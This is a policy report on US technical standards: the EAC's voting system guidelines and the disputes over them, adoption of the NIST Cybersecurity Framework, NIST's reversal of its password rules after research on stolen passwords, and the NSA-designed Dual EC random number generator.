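Version 2.0 has had much less federal funding. Between fiscal 2022 and 2026 Congress appropriated $265 million in general election grants, less than a tenth of the 2003 and 2004 total even before adjusting for inflation, and states can spend it on many things besides voting machines. The EAC says the move to version 2.0 will take time partly because state and local budgets are tight.

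### Who follows the guidelines

State law is the main reason manufacturers follow the guidelines. The figure of 41 states comes from a July 2025 report by the EAC and the National Conference of State Legislatures. An archived December 2020 copy of the EAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* gave a similar figure, "over 40." A joint fact sheet by the manufacturers, hosted by Hart InterCivic, counts 38 states and the District of Columbia and concludes that compliance is not really voluntary for them.

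These totals cover states that require full EAC certification as well as states that require only that an accredited laboratory test the machine or that it meet federal standards. The totals are based on laws and the EAC's list counts products, so neither shows what share of counties and towns vote on certified machines.

VotingWorks offers clearer evidence that certification matters. Before its system was certified, the company could sell it in "a very small number of states," its executive director, Ben Adida, told Stella. Afterward he expected to be able to sell it in almost every state. The company had spent nearly two years on testing because state laws made meeting the guidelines a condition of sale.

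Election offices have barely begun to adopt version 2.0. Texas was the sixth state to approve Vanguard, and Virginia has since followed. Eight of Virginia's 133 counties and cities have chosen it, according to Hart InterCivic's *Virginia and Hart Celebrate a New VVSG 2.0 Chapter with Verity Vanguard*. Six planned to use it for the first time in the November 2026 election, and two in 2027. The company has also announced its first sales to counties in Washington State.

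It is hard to tell how much the new guidelines influenced these purchases. The EAC lets election offices keep buying machines certified to version 1.0 if state law allows it, so a county that buys a newer one may value the stricter standard, or it may equally be replacing worn-out equipment with its usual supplier's latest model. According to *Election integrity requires free software* (Kooyman 2026), VotingWorks machines were due to serve voters in Mississippi and New Hampshire in 2026. But the company was already selling in a few states before its certification, so customers there are weak evidence that version 2.0 changed anyone's choice.

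More manufacturers are seeking certification. Late in 2026, eight systems were awaiting it, seven of them to version 2.0, according to the EAC's *Voting Systems Under Test* (2026). Three came from ES&S and one from Liberty Vote, which bought Dominion Voting Systems. The EAC accepted the first ES&S application in March 2026. If testing takes as long as it did for VotingWorks, ES&S will have a certified system in early 2028, leaving its customers little time to buy and install it before that year's presidential election.

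### Wireless hardware and barcodes

Two disputes have tested whether the guidelines are independent of interested parties. One concerned manufacturers, and the other concerned the president.

Many computer scientists read an earlier draft of version 2.0 as a ban on machines that contain wireless modems or chips. The Associated Press reported in February 2021, shortly before the commissioners voted, that the EAC's leaders had changed the wording. The adopted text forbids wireless connections but allows machines to contain disabled wireless hardware.

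Critics said that malicious software or a careless technician could turn a disabled radio back on, and that local officials would struggle to notice. They also objected to the EAC's private meetings with manufacturers while it was revising the draft. The EAC replied that the guidelines still banned wireless connections. Many ordinary computer parts have wireless chips built in, so banning the hardware would narrow the choice of parts and could raise costs.

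Both sides have a reasonable technical argument. Removing a radio is safer than switching it off, but a rule that few affordable parts can meet may delay better machines. The critics have a stronger case on procedure. HAVA requires drafts to go through a technical committee and two boards so that people outside the agency can examine them, and a late change to a major security rule weakens that check. The private meetings gave outsiders reason to suspect that manufacturers dictated the change, though they do not prove it.

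The barcode dispute began in March 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14248. The order directed the EAC to amend version 2.0 to require paper ballots that voters can verify, and to bar machines from recording votes in barcodes or QR codes except where voters with disabilities need them. It also directed the agency to review and recertify systems under the amended text and to withdraw certifications based on earlier standards.

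The technical concern is real because voters cannot read the codes that scanners count. Some machines print a voter's choices on the ballot as both text and a code. If the two differ, only a hand check of the text will reveal the error. Georgia's legislature voted in 2024 to stop counting votes from QR codes, well before the order. Defenders of the codes answer that audits of the printed text can catch a mismatch, and that many voters with disabilities rely on machines that print the codes.

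A ban on printing votes as codes would affect some manufacturers much more than others. ES&S and Dominion have sold machines that do this, whereas Hart InterCivic says in *Hart in the News* that it has never stored votes in barcodes. That makes it especially important for an independent body to weigh the evidence before setting the rule.

The part about withdrawing certifications was harder to defend because, in March 2025, the EAC had not yet certified any system to version 2.0. Withdrawing every certification based on an earlier standard would have left the country with no federally certified voting machines, while dozens of states had laws tied to the federal program. The EAC's own policy is that a new version does not decertify existing systems. Center for American Progress' *Decertifying a Voting System Takes More Than a Presidential Declaration* (2026), which Hovland wrote with Jadon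 Urogdy after being dismissed, points out that the agency's manual already sets a fact-based process for removing a certification.

The EAC followed the order only in part. Staff drafted the amendments and took them to the technical committee, which discussed them in one meeting and three working sessions, although the president had already chosen their main content. The commissioners never adopted the amendments. When the president removed the commissioners, he left the EAC unable to make the change he had ordered. Litigation over the order was still pending on September 1, 2026.

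The commissioners' conduct also affected the agency's reputation for neutrality. At a panel in October 2025, McCormick said that Democrats "need illegal citizens to increase their votes," a claim without evidence. Oregon's secretary of state, Tobias Read, called on her to leave, and an advocacy group asked a federal watchdog to investigate. McCormick's comments gave officials who use the guidelines a reason to doubt the commissioners who approve them, although the remarks did not change the guidelines themselves.

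### The case for the EAC and the case against it

In the interview with Stella, Hovland credits the EAC's continued work to procedures he and his colleagues had set up so that staff could work without a quorum. Certification went on within weeks of the dismissals. Defenders can also point out that the agency has kept 50 different state systems working from one technical baseline without any power to compel them. They think it is sensible to be patient with old machines, since a county that has just spent millions of dollars should not have to start again whenever the guidelines change. On this view, version 2.0 has been slow to arrive because secure machines take time to build and test, and because there is too little money to buy them.

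Critics say the guidelines are out of date for most of the time they are in use. Barbara Simons, who has served on the Board of Advisors since 2008, told Stella that the agency is "frozen in time until we have commissioners." Free Speech For People praised version 2.0 as careful and thorough but warned that it would achieve little if manufacturers could keep testing to a standard from 2005. The EAC stopped allowing new systems to be tested to the 2005 standard 33 months after adopting version 2.0.

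Much of the disagreement depends on what would happen without the EAC. States would still need someone to test their machines, and before 2002 they relied on a program run by their own election directors that used seldom-revised standards. The EAC has done better on testing, with a public list, published reports and staff who examine the laboratories' work. It has done no better at keeping the standards current. The Federal Election Commission took 12 years to replace its 1990 guidelines, while the EAC took 15 to replace version 1.0 with a version that manufacturers used.

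## The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary guide for managing the risk of cyberattacks. NIST published the first version in February 2014, a year after the president ordered it, and revised it in 2018 and 2024. Federal agencies, state legislatures and foreign governments have since adopted it, and NIST later copied its structure for the AI Risk Management Framework. Many organizations say they use it, but it is much less clear whether it has made them more secure, because few agencies have collected evidence on this.

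### From executive order to first version

In 2011 and 2012 Congress considered bills to protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids, banks and water systems, from cyberattacks. It passed none of them, and President Obama issued *Executive Order 13636* (2013) instead, according to the Congressional Research Service. The order directed NIST to lead the development of a cybersecurity framework, with 240 days to publish a preliminary version and a year to finish. It gave no agency new power to regulate.

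It also required NIST to use existing standards and industry practices "to the fullest extent possible." That instruction suited a small team because sound security standards already existed, including NIST's own catalog of controls for federal agencies and the international standard ISO 27001. Companies needed help choosing among them and explaining them to executives, so NIST could organize existing technical work without having to produce much that was new.

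NIST began with a public request for information about the standards and practices that companies already followed. Power Magazine reported that it received more than 245 responses from infrastructure owners, product vendors and consultants, and held five workshops. The draft came out in late October 2013, a few weeks after its deadline, which fell during a government shutdown. NIST published the final version on February 12, 2014, exactly a year after the order.

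Contractors helped with the framework from the start. NIST's Computer Security Division led the work, but Kevin Stine of NIST wrote the agency's summary of the framework with two employees of a company called G2 (Stine, Quill and Witte 2014). Stine now directs NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

This method produced a framework that industry accepted, but it required little evidence that the contents worked. NIST's *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2014) describes its contents as outcomes that industry identified as helpful, and it cites the standards "most frequently referenced during the Framework development process." Outsiders could follow the workshops and read the drafts to check that companies agreed on the contents, but they could not check whether those contents prevented breaches, because NIST had not chosen them on that basis. Vendors also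 took part, but NIST usually listed several competing standards for each outcome, which limited what any one vendor could gain.

### From an outcome to a control

The main part of the framework, called the Core, is a list of security outcomes. The 2024 version groups them under six functions:

- Govern: set the organization's strategy, roles and policies for cybersecurity, and oversee them.
- Identify: know what systems, data and suppliers the organization has, and what threatens them.
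- Protect: put safeguards in place.
- Detect: find and analyze possible attacks.
- Respond: contain an attack and report it.
- Recover: restore what the attack damaged.

Each function contains categories, and each category contains short outcome statements. The 2018 version had 108 of these statements. NIST pairs each one with references to standards that describe ways to achieve it. One line from the 2014 version works like this:

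| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Protect |
| Category | Data Security |
| Outcome | "Data-at-rest is protected" |
| One of the references | Control SC-28 in NIST's catalog of security controls, on protecting stored information |
| What a company might do | Encrypt the drives of its laptops and servers, and store the keys separately |

The framework supplies only the first four rows. "Data at rest" means stored data, rather than data moving across a network. A company could protect it in other ways, such as keeping backups offline. NIST (2024) states that the framework does not prescribe how to achieve an outcome, and NIST does not check whether a company has achieved it.

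To apply the Core, an organization describes the outcomes it achieves now in a "current profile" and the ones it wants in a "target profile." It then compares the two, ranks the gaps and writes a plan to close them. It can also rate how rigorously it manages risk, using four tiers from "partial" to "adaptive." An organization in the top tier does not necessarily have the most secure systems.

The executive order called for a "prioritized" approach, but NIST leaves the priorities to each organization and says the order of the outcomes does not indicate their importance. A bank with a large security team can rank a hundred outcomes, but a small water utility may not know where to start. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, later published a shorter list of high-priority goals, each matched to a practice in the framework.

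### How it spread

In December 2014, the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act made supporting the framework a continuing duty of NIST. In May 2017, President Trump ordered the heads of federal agencies to use it and to report within 90 days on how they would do so. A year later, the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security rated 71 of 96 agencies "at risk" or "high risk," partly because they had not adopted elements of the framework.

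States offered companies a legal incentive to adopt the framework. Ohio's 2018 law gives businesses a defense against tort claims over data breaches, but not against contract claims. To use it, a business must have a written security program that "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework, such as NIST's, ISO 27001 or a set of controls from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. How extensive the program must be depends on the company's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data. To avoid locking in an old edition, the law gives companies that rely on NIST's framework a year to conform to each revision.

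Other states have adopted variations on this idea:

| State | Year | Benefit to a business with a qualifying program |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 2018 | A defense against tort claims over a data breach |
| Utah | 2021 | A similar defense |
| Connecticut | 2021 | Protection from punitive damages in most cases |
| Iowa | 2023 | A defense modeled on Ohio's |
| Texas | 2025 | Protection from punitive damages, for businesses with fewer than 250 employees |

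Florida's legislature passed a broader version in 2024, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it, arguing that protecting companies that only substantially complied with a standard could leave residents' data less secure. The effect of the state laws is hard to measure because a company claims the benefit only after someone sues it, so there is no public list of companies that improved their security to qualify.

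Insurers and regulators give companies other reasons to use the framework. Many measures cyber insurers ask about, such as offline backups and multi-factor authentication, correspond to outcomes in the framework. Banks and other financial firms developed a version that maps the framework to rules they must already follow. Treasury officials told federal auditors that such firms concentrated on what regulators required and were unlikely to implement the framework unless regulators made them.

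By October 2021, the framework was available in seven languages besides English, including Arabic, Japanese and Polish, and many foreign governments had adopted it, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022). NIST had counted about 1.6 million downloads, up from half a million in early 2019.

### The 2018 and 2024 revisions

NIST issued version 1.1, a modest update, in April 2018. Version 2.0, issued in February 2024, added the Govern function, gave more attention to the security of suppliers, and extended the framework from critical infrastructure to organizations of every kind. According to *NIST Unveils Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley, NIST released version 2.0 well before the late 2024 deadline set by a White House strategy.

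Almost six years passed between the two revisions, which is a long time in cybersecurity. To limit how outdated the framework becomes, NIST keeps the main document short and general and publishes the references, examples and beginners' guides separately online, where it can update them more often. A new version of the framework also takes effect far more easily than a new version of the voting system guidelines, because manufacturers don't have to build products to meet it and laboratories don't have to test them.

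*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte 2026), a NIST draft published in October, uses the framework's six functions to connect cybersecurity with the other risks that an organization's leaders manage. Gregory Witte also co-wrote the 2014 summary. He was a contractor then and still is, now at a different company, so some of NIST's longest experience with the framework is outside its own staff.

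### What the surveys counted

The 2014 act required the GAO to review the framework periodically. The GAO found that nobody knew how many organizations used the framework, and in its second review it recommended that the federal agencies responsible for each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors find out. By November 2021, those agencies had determined adoption among some organizations in three sectors and had begun to do so in four others. They had taken no steps in the remaining nine.

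The figures that do exist come from very different kinds of counting:

| Who counted | Whom they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, interviews reported in 2020 | 12 selected organizations in six sectors | 6 "fully" and 6 "partially" used the framework |
| CISA, survey in late 2019 | 100 small and midsize businesses that replied, all in the information technology sector | 63 used it, alone or with other standards |
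| Energy Department, poll reported in 2022 | Cybersecurity experts at energy companies; the poll went to 145 people at 77 companies | 59 percent used it with the department's own model, and 12 percent used it without |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), assessments to October 2021 | 264 water utilities eligible for voluntary assessments | 146 had adopted it |
| Defense Department, June 2020 | Contracts, except those for off-the-shelf products | About 95 percent included a clause requiring a related NIST standard |
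| Health department, 2023 | Hospitals that replied to an outside survey | They had adopted 70.7 percent of the framework |

None of these surveys used a random sample of a sector, and people who answer a survey about cybersecurity are probably more interested in it than those who do not. The Agriculture Department sent questions to about 350 representatives of the food sector and got too few replies to use.

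The definition of a framework "user" matters as much as the sample. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) counted an organization as a "full" user if it used all the framework's elements and as a "partial" user if it used some. It reported that two of the six partial users counted themselves as users only because they followed ISO 27001, which overlaps with the framework. Those two might have had the same security programs even if NIST had never published the framework.

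The defense figure measures what contracts said, not whether contractors obeyed the clause. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that officials did not consistently track compliance. The hospital figure of 70.7 percent is an average share of the framework, not the share of hospitals that use it. "Adoption" among water utilities could also be limited. When first assessed, the 146 adopters reported carrying out only 38 percent of the activities in the framework.

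Officials gave several reasons why they could not do better. Eight of the nine agencies told the GAO that organizations did not have to report improvements because the framework was voluntary. The Treasury Department said it had no authority to make financial firms answer and that surveying some 800,000 of them would be difficult. The water sector had been reluctant to share sensitive information about its security. In 2020 NIST started a program on measuring information security, but Energy Department officials said it helped individual organizations manage their risks and did not measure adoption across a sector.

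These problems stem partly from how the executive order divided the work. NIST wrote the framework, and other agencies had to promote it and track its use. Those agencies had their own priorities, and the organizations they asked could decline to answer.

The GAO's 2020 report made ten recommendations, nine of which asked the agencies responsible for the sectors to collect and report improvements. By June 2026 the GAO had closed eight of the ten, leaving open those to the Energy and Treasury departments. Closing a recommendation did not always mean that anyone had found an improvement. The GAO closed the Agriculture Department's after the department concluded that the extent of improvement in the food sector was "unknown" because companies were unwilling to share information.

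### Whether users became more secure

A company can adopt the framework without becoming more secure, for example by writing an excellent profile and never fixing the gaps it finds. Companies that have never heard of NIST can also encrypt their data and test their backups. Showing that the framework improves security would therefore require comparing users with similar non-users on measures such as breaches or unpatched flaws.

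The evidence that the agencies gave the GAO falls short of that. The clearest before-and-after figures come from 146 water utilities, which reported carrying out 50 percent of the framework's activities after two follow-up assessments, up from 38 percent. The EPA's free help may have caused much of this increase, but the utilities had volunteered for it, and the EPA had no comparison group. The figures also measure only reported use of the framework, so they don't show whether using it stopped any attacks.

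The Defense Department reported that companies that had assessed themselves more than once improved their security practices by an average of 42 percent. This figure has the same weaknesses, and companies that return for a second assessment are likely to be the ones making progress.

The Department of Homeland Security came closer to measuring security directly. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, scans the networks of organizations that sign up for the service, looking for flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The average number of such flaws fell between April 2022 and June 2023. However, organizations learn from the scans what to fix, so the decline could have happened without the framework.

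The 12 organizations that the GAO interviewed reported more modest benefits. Four reported great improvement, six reported some improvement, and two reported little. One of the four said that the framework's common language had made it easier to discuss security budgets, which then rose. The GAO's definition of "some improvement" included benefits that an organization could have achieved without the framework, and one organization in that group said it would have used another framework instead. One that reported little improvement already had a strong program built on international standards.

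Energy Department officials pointed out a more basic difficulty. If a company installs a security tool to meet the framework and the tool stops an attack, the company cannot tell whether to credit the tool or the framework. Better surveys would not solve that problem, though comparing similar companies over several years might.

*Secure coding for web applications* (2025), a review of security frameworks, praises the NIST framework's flexibility but argues that its abstraction can hinder organizations without their own experts and often leads to inconsistent adoption. *SoK* (2026) uses the framework's six functions to sort research on quantum-resistant encryption. Neither paper tests whether organizations that use the framework have fewer breaches.

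### Easy to adopt, or a common language?

Critics can argue that the framework spread because it is easy to adopt. It prescribes no specific controls, NIST does not inspect anyone, and each organization chooses its own target. A company could set a target close to what it already does and truthfully say that it uses the framework. The White House's *Cybersecurity — Executive Order 13636* acknowledged in 2013 that leading firms were already using strong controls, and the framework collected such practices so that others could copy them. The firms that had the most to learn from these practices were also the least able to turn the framework's general outcomes into working controls.

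The framework's defenders reply that a shared vocabulary was the aim. Ginovsky's *NIST issues framework to protect critical systems* reports that in 2014 a Commerce Department official called the framework a "consensus description" of what a full security program needs. The 2014 text was also presented as a common language for describing current security, setting targets and discussing risk with outsiders. Companies can use it to tell suppliers what they expect, and executives can use it to ask technical teams where the gaps are. A stricter document would probably have had fewer users and gone out of date sooner.

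The evidence for this reply is better than the evidence on security. CISA's goals, the financial sector's profile and the Energy Department's model all connect to the framework's terms, and researchers use its functions as ready-made categories. The law firm Jones Day's *NIST Extends its Cybersecurity Framework to Cover Evolving Threats and Governance* reports that organizations increasingly use the framework to design and measure security programs.

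The framework's common vocabulary has not led to consistent regulations. In July 2026 the GAO reported that federal agencies had made limited progress in reconciling their cybersecurity regulations, some of which may duplicate or contradict one another. Industry representatives were still raising the subject of standardized terminology at a panel the GAO convened in September 2025, more than 11 years after the framework first appeared.

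The defenders' reply also leaves out part of the framework's original purpose. The executive order called for a framework "to reduce cyber risks to critical infrastructure," and a shared language was a means to that end. In at least one sector, the government decided that voluntary adoption was not enough. In May 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States, caused regional gas shortages. Within about two months the Transportation Security Administration had issued two binding directives requiring operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents, test their existing practices and write contingency plans. By the end of the year freight and passenger railroads faced similar requirements. The framework had listed outcomes on testing and contingency planning since 2014, but pipeline operators had not been required to meet them.

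## NIST's password rules and their reversal

For years, many employers made staff choose passwords with a capital letter, a number and a symbol, and replace them every few months. NIST helped spread such rules through Special Publication 800-63, its guideline on confirming who is logging in to federal computer systems. Password rules are specific, which makes them easier to test than the general outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework. Researchers tested NIST's reasoning against millions of stolen passwords and found it wrong, and in 2017 NIST reversed its advice.

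### What the guideline recommended

The public draft of *Recommendation for Electronic Authentication* (Burr, Polk and Dodson, 2004) is from January 2004 and the first final version followed in June, though news reports usually date the guideline to 2003. According to a NIST bulletin (2004), the White House budget office had defined four levels of confidence in a user's identity in a memo and asked NIST which technologies would meet each one. Passwords alone could meet only the lowest two. At Level 1, an attacker who knew a user's name could have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing the password during its lifetime. At Level 2 the limit was 1 in 16,384.

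Agencies could meet these limits by making passwords harder to guess or by allowing fewer attempts. An eight-page appendix to the 2006 version of *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Burr, Dodson and Polk) showed how to estimate the difficulty of guessing a password. It used entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. A password of *l* characters picked at random from *b* symbols has an entropy of log₂(*b*^*l*) bits. Eight random characters from the 94 on a keyboard therefore have about 52 bits, or 6 quadrillion possibilities.

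People do not choose passwords at random, so the authors borrowed from the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had asked people to guess the next letter in English text. They scored passwords as follows:

- 4 bits for the first character
- 2 bits for each of the next seven
- 1.5 bits for each character from the 9th to the 20th, and 1 bit for each after that
- 6 bits if the system requires both capitals and characters that are not letters
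- up to 6 bits if the system rejects common words and passwords

An eight-character password scores 18 bits, or 30 with both rules in force. At Level 2, an attacker could then have 65,536 guesses (2³⁰ ÷ 2¹⁴). In one of the document's examples, the system locks an account for a day after six failures and makes users change their passwords every two years. An attacker gets 4,380 guesses in that time, well within the limit.

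The appendix did not order anyone to require mixed characters, but a security manager could get a higher score simply by demanding a capital letter and a symbol. Reilly (2017), in *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong*, wrote that the appendix recommended new passwords every 90 days, but the intervals in the appendix's examples are two years and ten years.

NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* based its password scores on very little evidence. It cited a lack of data on the passwords people choose under particular rules, and said that system administrators were reluctant to share what they had. Gizmodo reported that the lead author, Bill Burr, relied mostly on a white paper from the 1980s. The guideline called its scoring method "a very rough rule of thumb." It predicted that users would put the capital first and the symbol last, or swap "$" for "s," and judged the benefit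 of requiring mixed characters "probably modest." It still gave that requirement 6 bits, which implies that the rule multiplies an attacker's work by 64.

### How the rules reached workplaces

NIST's predecessor recommended mixed-character password rules in 1985, according to *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale* (Alroomi and Li, 2023). NIST's 2004 guideline gave these rules a numerical justification and made them part of a system that federal agencies had to use.

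The advice then spread through other documents. In the trade press, Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005) explained the formulas to government technology staff. A federal notice on requesting grant payments included the guideline by Burr and colleagues as a supporting document. In *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies*, Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues doubted that any other document had influenced password policies as much as the guideline. They cited draft White House guidance on federal identity cards and a NIST guide to the security rule for health records, which carried the advice to organizations outside government. The Wall Street Journal later called the appendix a "Hammurabi Code of passwords" for agencies, universities and large companies, as quoted in Slashdot's *The Man Who Wrote the Password Rules Regrets Doing So*.

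Auditors and security testers also enforced password rules. Secure Ideas (2018), a security testing firm, wrote that it often cited clients for weak password policies. Some clients replied that they were using Microsoft's default complexity rules, so by then the rules were built into ordinary office software.

None of this shows how many organizations would have required mixed characters anyway. Alroomi and Li describe the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement, a survey of 69 websites in 2007 and again in 2009. Between those years, 45 percent of the sites changed their policies, and length and complexity requirements became more common, but the survey did not establish why.

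### The test against stolen passwords

A 2010 study by Weir and colleagues used data that NIST had lacked. An attacker had broken into RockYou, a company that made applications for social networks, and posted more than 32 million users' passwords online. The researchers divided the passwords into lists of a million. They used five lists to learn which passwords were most common, then guessed those first against a separate list. They made only as many guesses as NIST's formula permitted.

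| Minimum length | NIST's entropy score | Guesses allowed at Level 1 | Passwords NIST's limit would let attackers guess | Passwords guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 16 bits | 64 | 0.097% | 3.21% |
| 8 | 18 bits | 256 | 0.097% | 6.04% |
| 9 | 19.5 bits | 724 | 0.097% | 7.19% |
| 10 | 21 bits | 2,048 | 0.097% | 7.12% |

For passwords of at least eight characters, attackers would have succeeded about 62 times as often as NIST intended. At Level 2, they would have guessed 2.19 percent of passwords within 16 tries, against a limit of 0.0061 percent. Rejecting the 50,000 most common passwords greatly reduced attackers' success rate, but it was still about nine times the limit at both levels.

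NIST's formula treats all passwords as equally likely, so an attacker's success rises in proportion to the number of guesses. Real attackers try common passwords such as "123456" first, so they succeed quickly against careless users and then slow down. The formula therefore overstates the safety of common passwords and understates that of unusual ones. For passwords of at least seven characters, it predicts that 50,000 guesses would crack 76 percent, but the researchers cracked just over 25 percent with that many.

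They also found that among passwords of at least seven characters that mixed digits with other characters, 77 percent had the digits at the end. Adding "1" to each guess cracked 11 percent of them. Among seven-letter strings containing capitals, about 89 percent were either entirely in capitals or had only the first letter capitalized.

Suppose a system requires eight characters, including a capital, a digit and a symbol, and a user turns "monkey" into "Monkey1!". An attacker with a list of the 5,000 likeliest six-letter words can capitalize each one, add "1!" and find the password within 5,000 guesses. Guessing the bare word would take as many, so the rule adds no protection against this attack. Trying every digit with each of the ten most popular symbols takes 500,000 guesses, a tiny fraction of the 6 quadrillion possible random eight-character passwords. If the system then forces a change,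 the user can switch to "Monkey2!", which is among those 500,000 guesses.

The study is limited because RockYou's users were not protecting bank accounts or office networks, and no single policy had made them add digits or capitals. People who add symbols by choice may be more careful than those who are forced to. Passwords with capitals or symbols were harder to guess after the first few attempts, but the extra characters did not protect the users who chose the most obvious passwords. The researchers got similar results with the other stolen lists they tried, most of which were even easier to crack. *The science of guessing*, Bonneau's analysis of data on almost 70 million Yahoo users, also abandoned Shannon's entropy as a measure, because no sample of realistic size is large enough to estimate it.

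### The reversal

NIST took seven years to act on this evidence. It published a revised guideline in December 2011, but Morgan (2011) told a mailing list on identity assurance that the appendix still had "a lot of material about password entropy." The British government changed its advice in 2015. NIST's complete rewrite in June 2017 largely followed the British approach, according to the security research blog Bentham's Gaze.

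That August, Burr, by then 72 and retired, told the Wall Street Journal, "Much of what I did I now regret." He said the rules drove people "bananas" and that people still chose bad passwords. His candor was unusual, but headline writers blamed him alone for a document that had three authors and that NIST had reviewed, published and left in force for 13 years.

NIST completed the next revision, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), on July 31, 2025, after drafts in December 2022 and August 2024. Five of its seven authors worked for NIST and two for outside firms. The revision turned the most important advice of 2017 into requirements. In NIST's guidelines, "shall" means a rule is mandatory for anyone claiming to comply, and "should" means it is a recommendation.

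| | 2004 to 2017 | 2017 revision | 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | None fixed; longer passwords score more | Must be at least 8 characters | Must be at least 15, or 8 if the user also needs a second proof of identity |
| Mixed characters | Score 6 extra bits | Should not require them | Must not require them |
| Regular changes | No fixed interval | Should not require them | Must not require them |
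| Change after evidence of a breach | Must cancel a password within 72 hours at Level 2 | Must require it | Must require it |
| Check against common or stolen passwords | Scores up to 6 extra bits | Must do it | Must do it |
| Longest password allowed | Not specified | Should be at least 64 characters | Should be at least 64 characters |

Both revisions also advise accepting spaces and all ordinary keyboard symbols, so that people can use phrases. In an appendix to the 2025 text, NIST relies mainly on length rather than entropy, which is hard to estimate for passwords that people choose. The reference list now includes the study by Weir and colleagues.

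### What websites did next

Five years after the reversal, most leading websites were not following the new advice. Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan (2022), in *Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices*, worked out the rules of 120 of the most popular English-language sites by testing which passwords they accepted. To pass, a site had to meet three conditions, as Bitwarden, a maker of password software, summarized them:

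- It accepted no more than five of 40 very common or easily guessed passwords.
- It required at least eight characters or had an accurate strength meter.
- It did not require particular types of character.

Only 15 sites, or 13 percent, passed. According to the study's results page at Princeton University, 54 sites, or 45 percent, still required particular character types. More worryingly, 71 sites blocked none of the 40 common passwords, and 19 more blocked fewer than half. Many sites had therefore kept the rule NIST dropped without adding the check it now required.

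Alroomi and Li examined a much wider range of sites with software that tried to open accounts using test passwords. In December 2021, they used it to work out the password policies of 20,119 of the million most popular sites. Mixed-character rules were less common in this group. About 18 percent of sites required a digit, compared with 29 percent of the top 10,000. But 75 percent accepted passwords shorter than eight characters, 88 percent accepted a common stolen password, and 39 percent accepted "123456."

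About 31 percent of the sites met the 2017 recommendations that Alroomi and Li tested, but only 1.8 percent met the mandatory rules on length and weak passwords. The 31 percent figure is poor evidence that sites adopted the guidance, because a site that accepts almost any password also meets the recommendations. The most common policy, at 8.3 percent of sites, was to accept any password, even a single character. Alroomi and Li also counted 42 percent of sites as matching the lowest level of the 2004 guideline, but a site only had to require six characters and allow symbols to match, so that figure does not show that mixed-character rules survived.

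Software defaults probably mattered more than whether site owners had read NIST's guidance. Nearly 40 percent of the sites had a minimum password length of five characters, and 85 percent of a sample of these used Shopify, an online store platform whose default was five. Alroomi and Li estimated that if Shopify raised its default to eight, up to a third of all the sites they studied could meet modern advice on length.

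NordPass, another seller of password software, later scanned the 1,000 most visited sites and found that 58 percent accepted passwords without special characters, TechRadar reported. NordPass counted that as a weakness. Its own standard, which only 1 percent of sites met, still included a mix of characters, so some security companies were still promoting the old rule.

Several things probably kept the old rules in use after NIST reversed them. An auditor can quickly confirm that a system requires a symbol, and a manager who removes the requirement may appear to be weakening security. Dropping a rule also leaves in place the passwords people created under it, and forcing everyone to choose new ones is unpopular. Other official advice still contradicted NIST's, including a 2014 Defense Department guide that required four types of character and German government guidance from 2020. In March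 2026, nearly nine years after NIST's reversal, Vicente (2026) was still warning audit teams in *NIST password guidelines* that 90-day password changes and mandatory mixed characters did not follow NIST's guidance.

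## NIST's cryptography standards and the NSA

NIST's encryption standards bind federal agencies, and much commercial software follows them too, because vendors would rather build one product for every customer. Buyers cannot easily judge these standards, since encryption with a hidden weakness works like sound encryption, so they depend on the people who chose the design. By law, NIST must consult the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's secrets and also breaks other people's codes. That arrangement failed badly in 2006, when NIST standardized a random number generator that the NSA had designed. NIST chose its next major set of standards through a public competition, which drew on far more expertise than it had on staff.

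### The Dual EC generator

Encryption needs random numbers. When a browser connects to a bank, each computer picks some, and the two use them to work out the key that scrambles their traffic. Someone who can predict the numbers can work out the key without attacking the encryption itself.

In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating random numbers. The NSA had designed one of them, Dual EC, which uses elliptic curves (equations whose points a computer can easily combine but not easily separate again). Dual EC was about a thousand times slower than the alternatives. Cryptographers had shown earlier that year that its output was slightly uneven, a defect in a random number generator, but NIST included it in the standard.

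Dual EC relies on two constants, the points *P* and *Q*, which NIST printed in the standard. The generator holds a secret number *s* and repeats two steps:

1. Multiply *Q* by *s*, take the first coordinate of the result, drop 16 of its bits and output the rest.
2. Multiply *P* by *s* and keep the first coordinate of the result as the new secret.

An observer who sees the output cannot work backward to *s*. But if whoever chose the constants first picked a number *d* and then set *P* = *dQ*, that person can recover the point *sQ* by trying all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. Multiplying it by *d* gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, and the first coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next secret. That person can then predict every later output. The numbers still look random to anyone without *d*, and nobody can find *d* by studying *P* and *Q*.

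Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They recovered the secret from only about 32 bytes of output, using constants they had made themselves. They accused no one because they could not tell whether anybody had kept a *d* for the official constants. The standard described how users could generate their own constants, which would have removed the danger, but NIST did not require them to do so.

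Three years earlier, in October 2004, NIST cryptographer John Kelsey had asked a consultant working on the draft where *Q* came from. According to emails that NIST later released, the consultant answered that the NSA had rejected a more transparent way of choosing it and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. NIST did not settle the matter before publishing.

Dual EC was slow and should have had few users, but RSA Security, a large supplier of encryption software, had made it the default in one of its toolkits in 2004, before NIST approved it. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the company $10 million under a contract that set this default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

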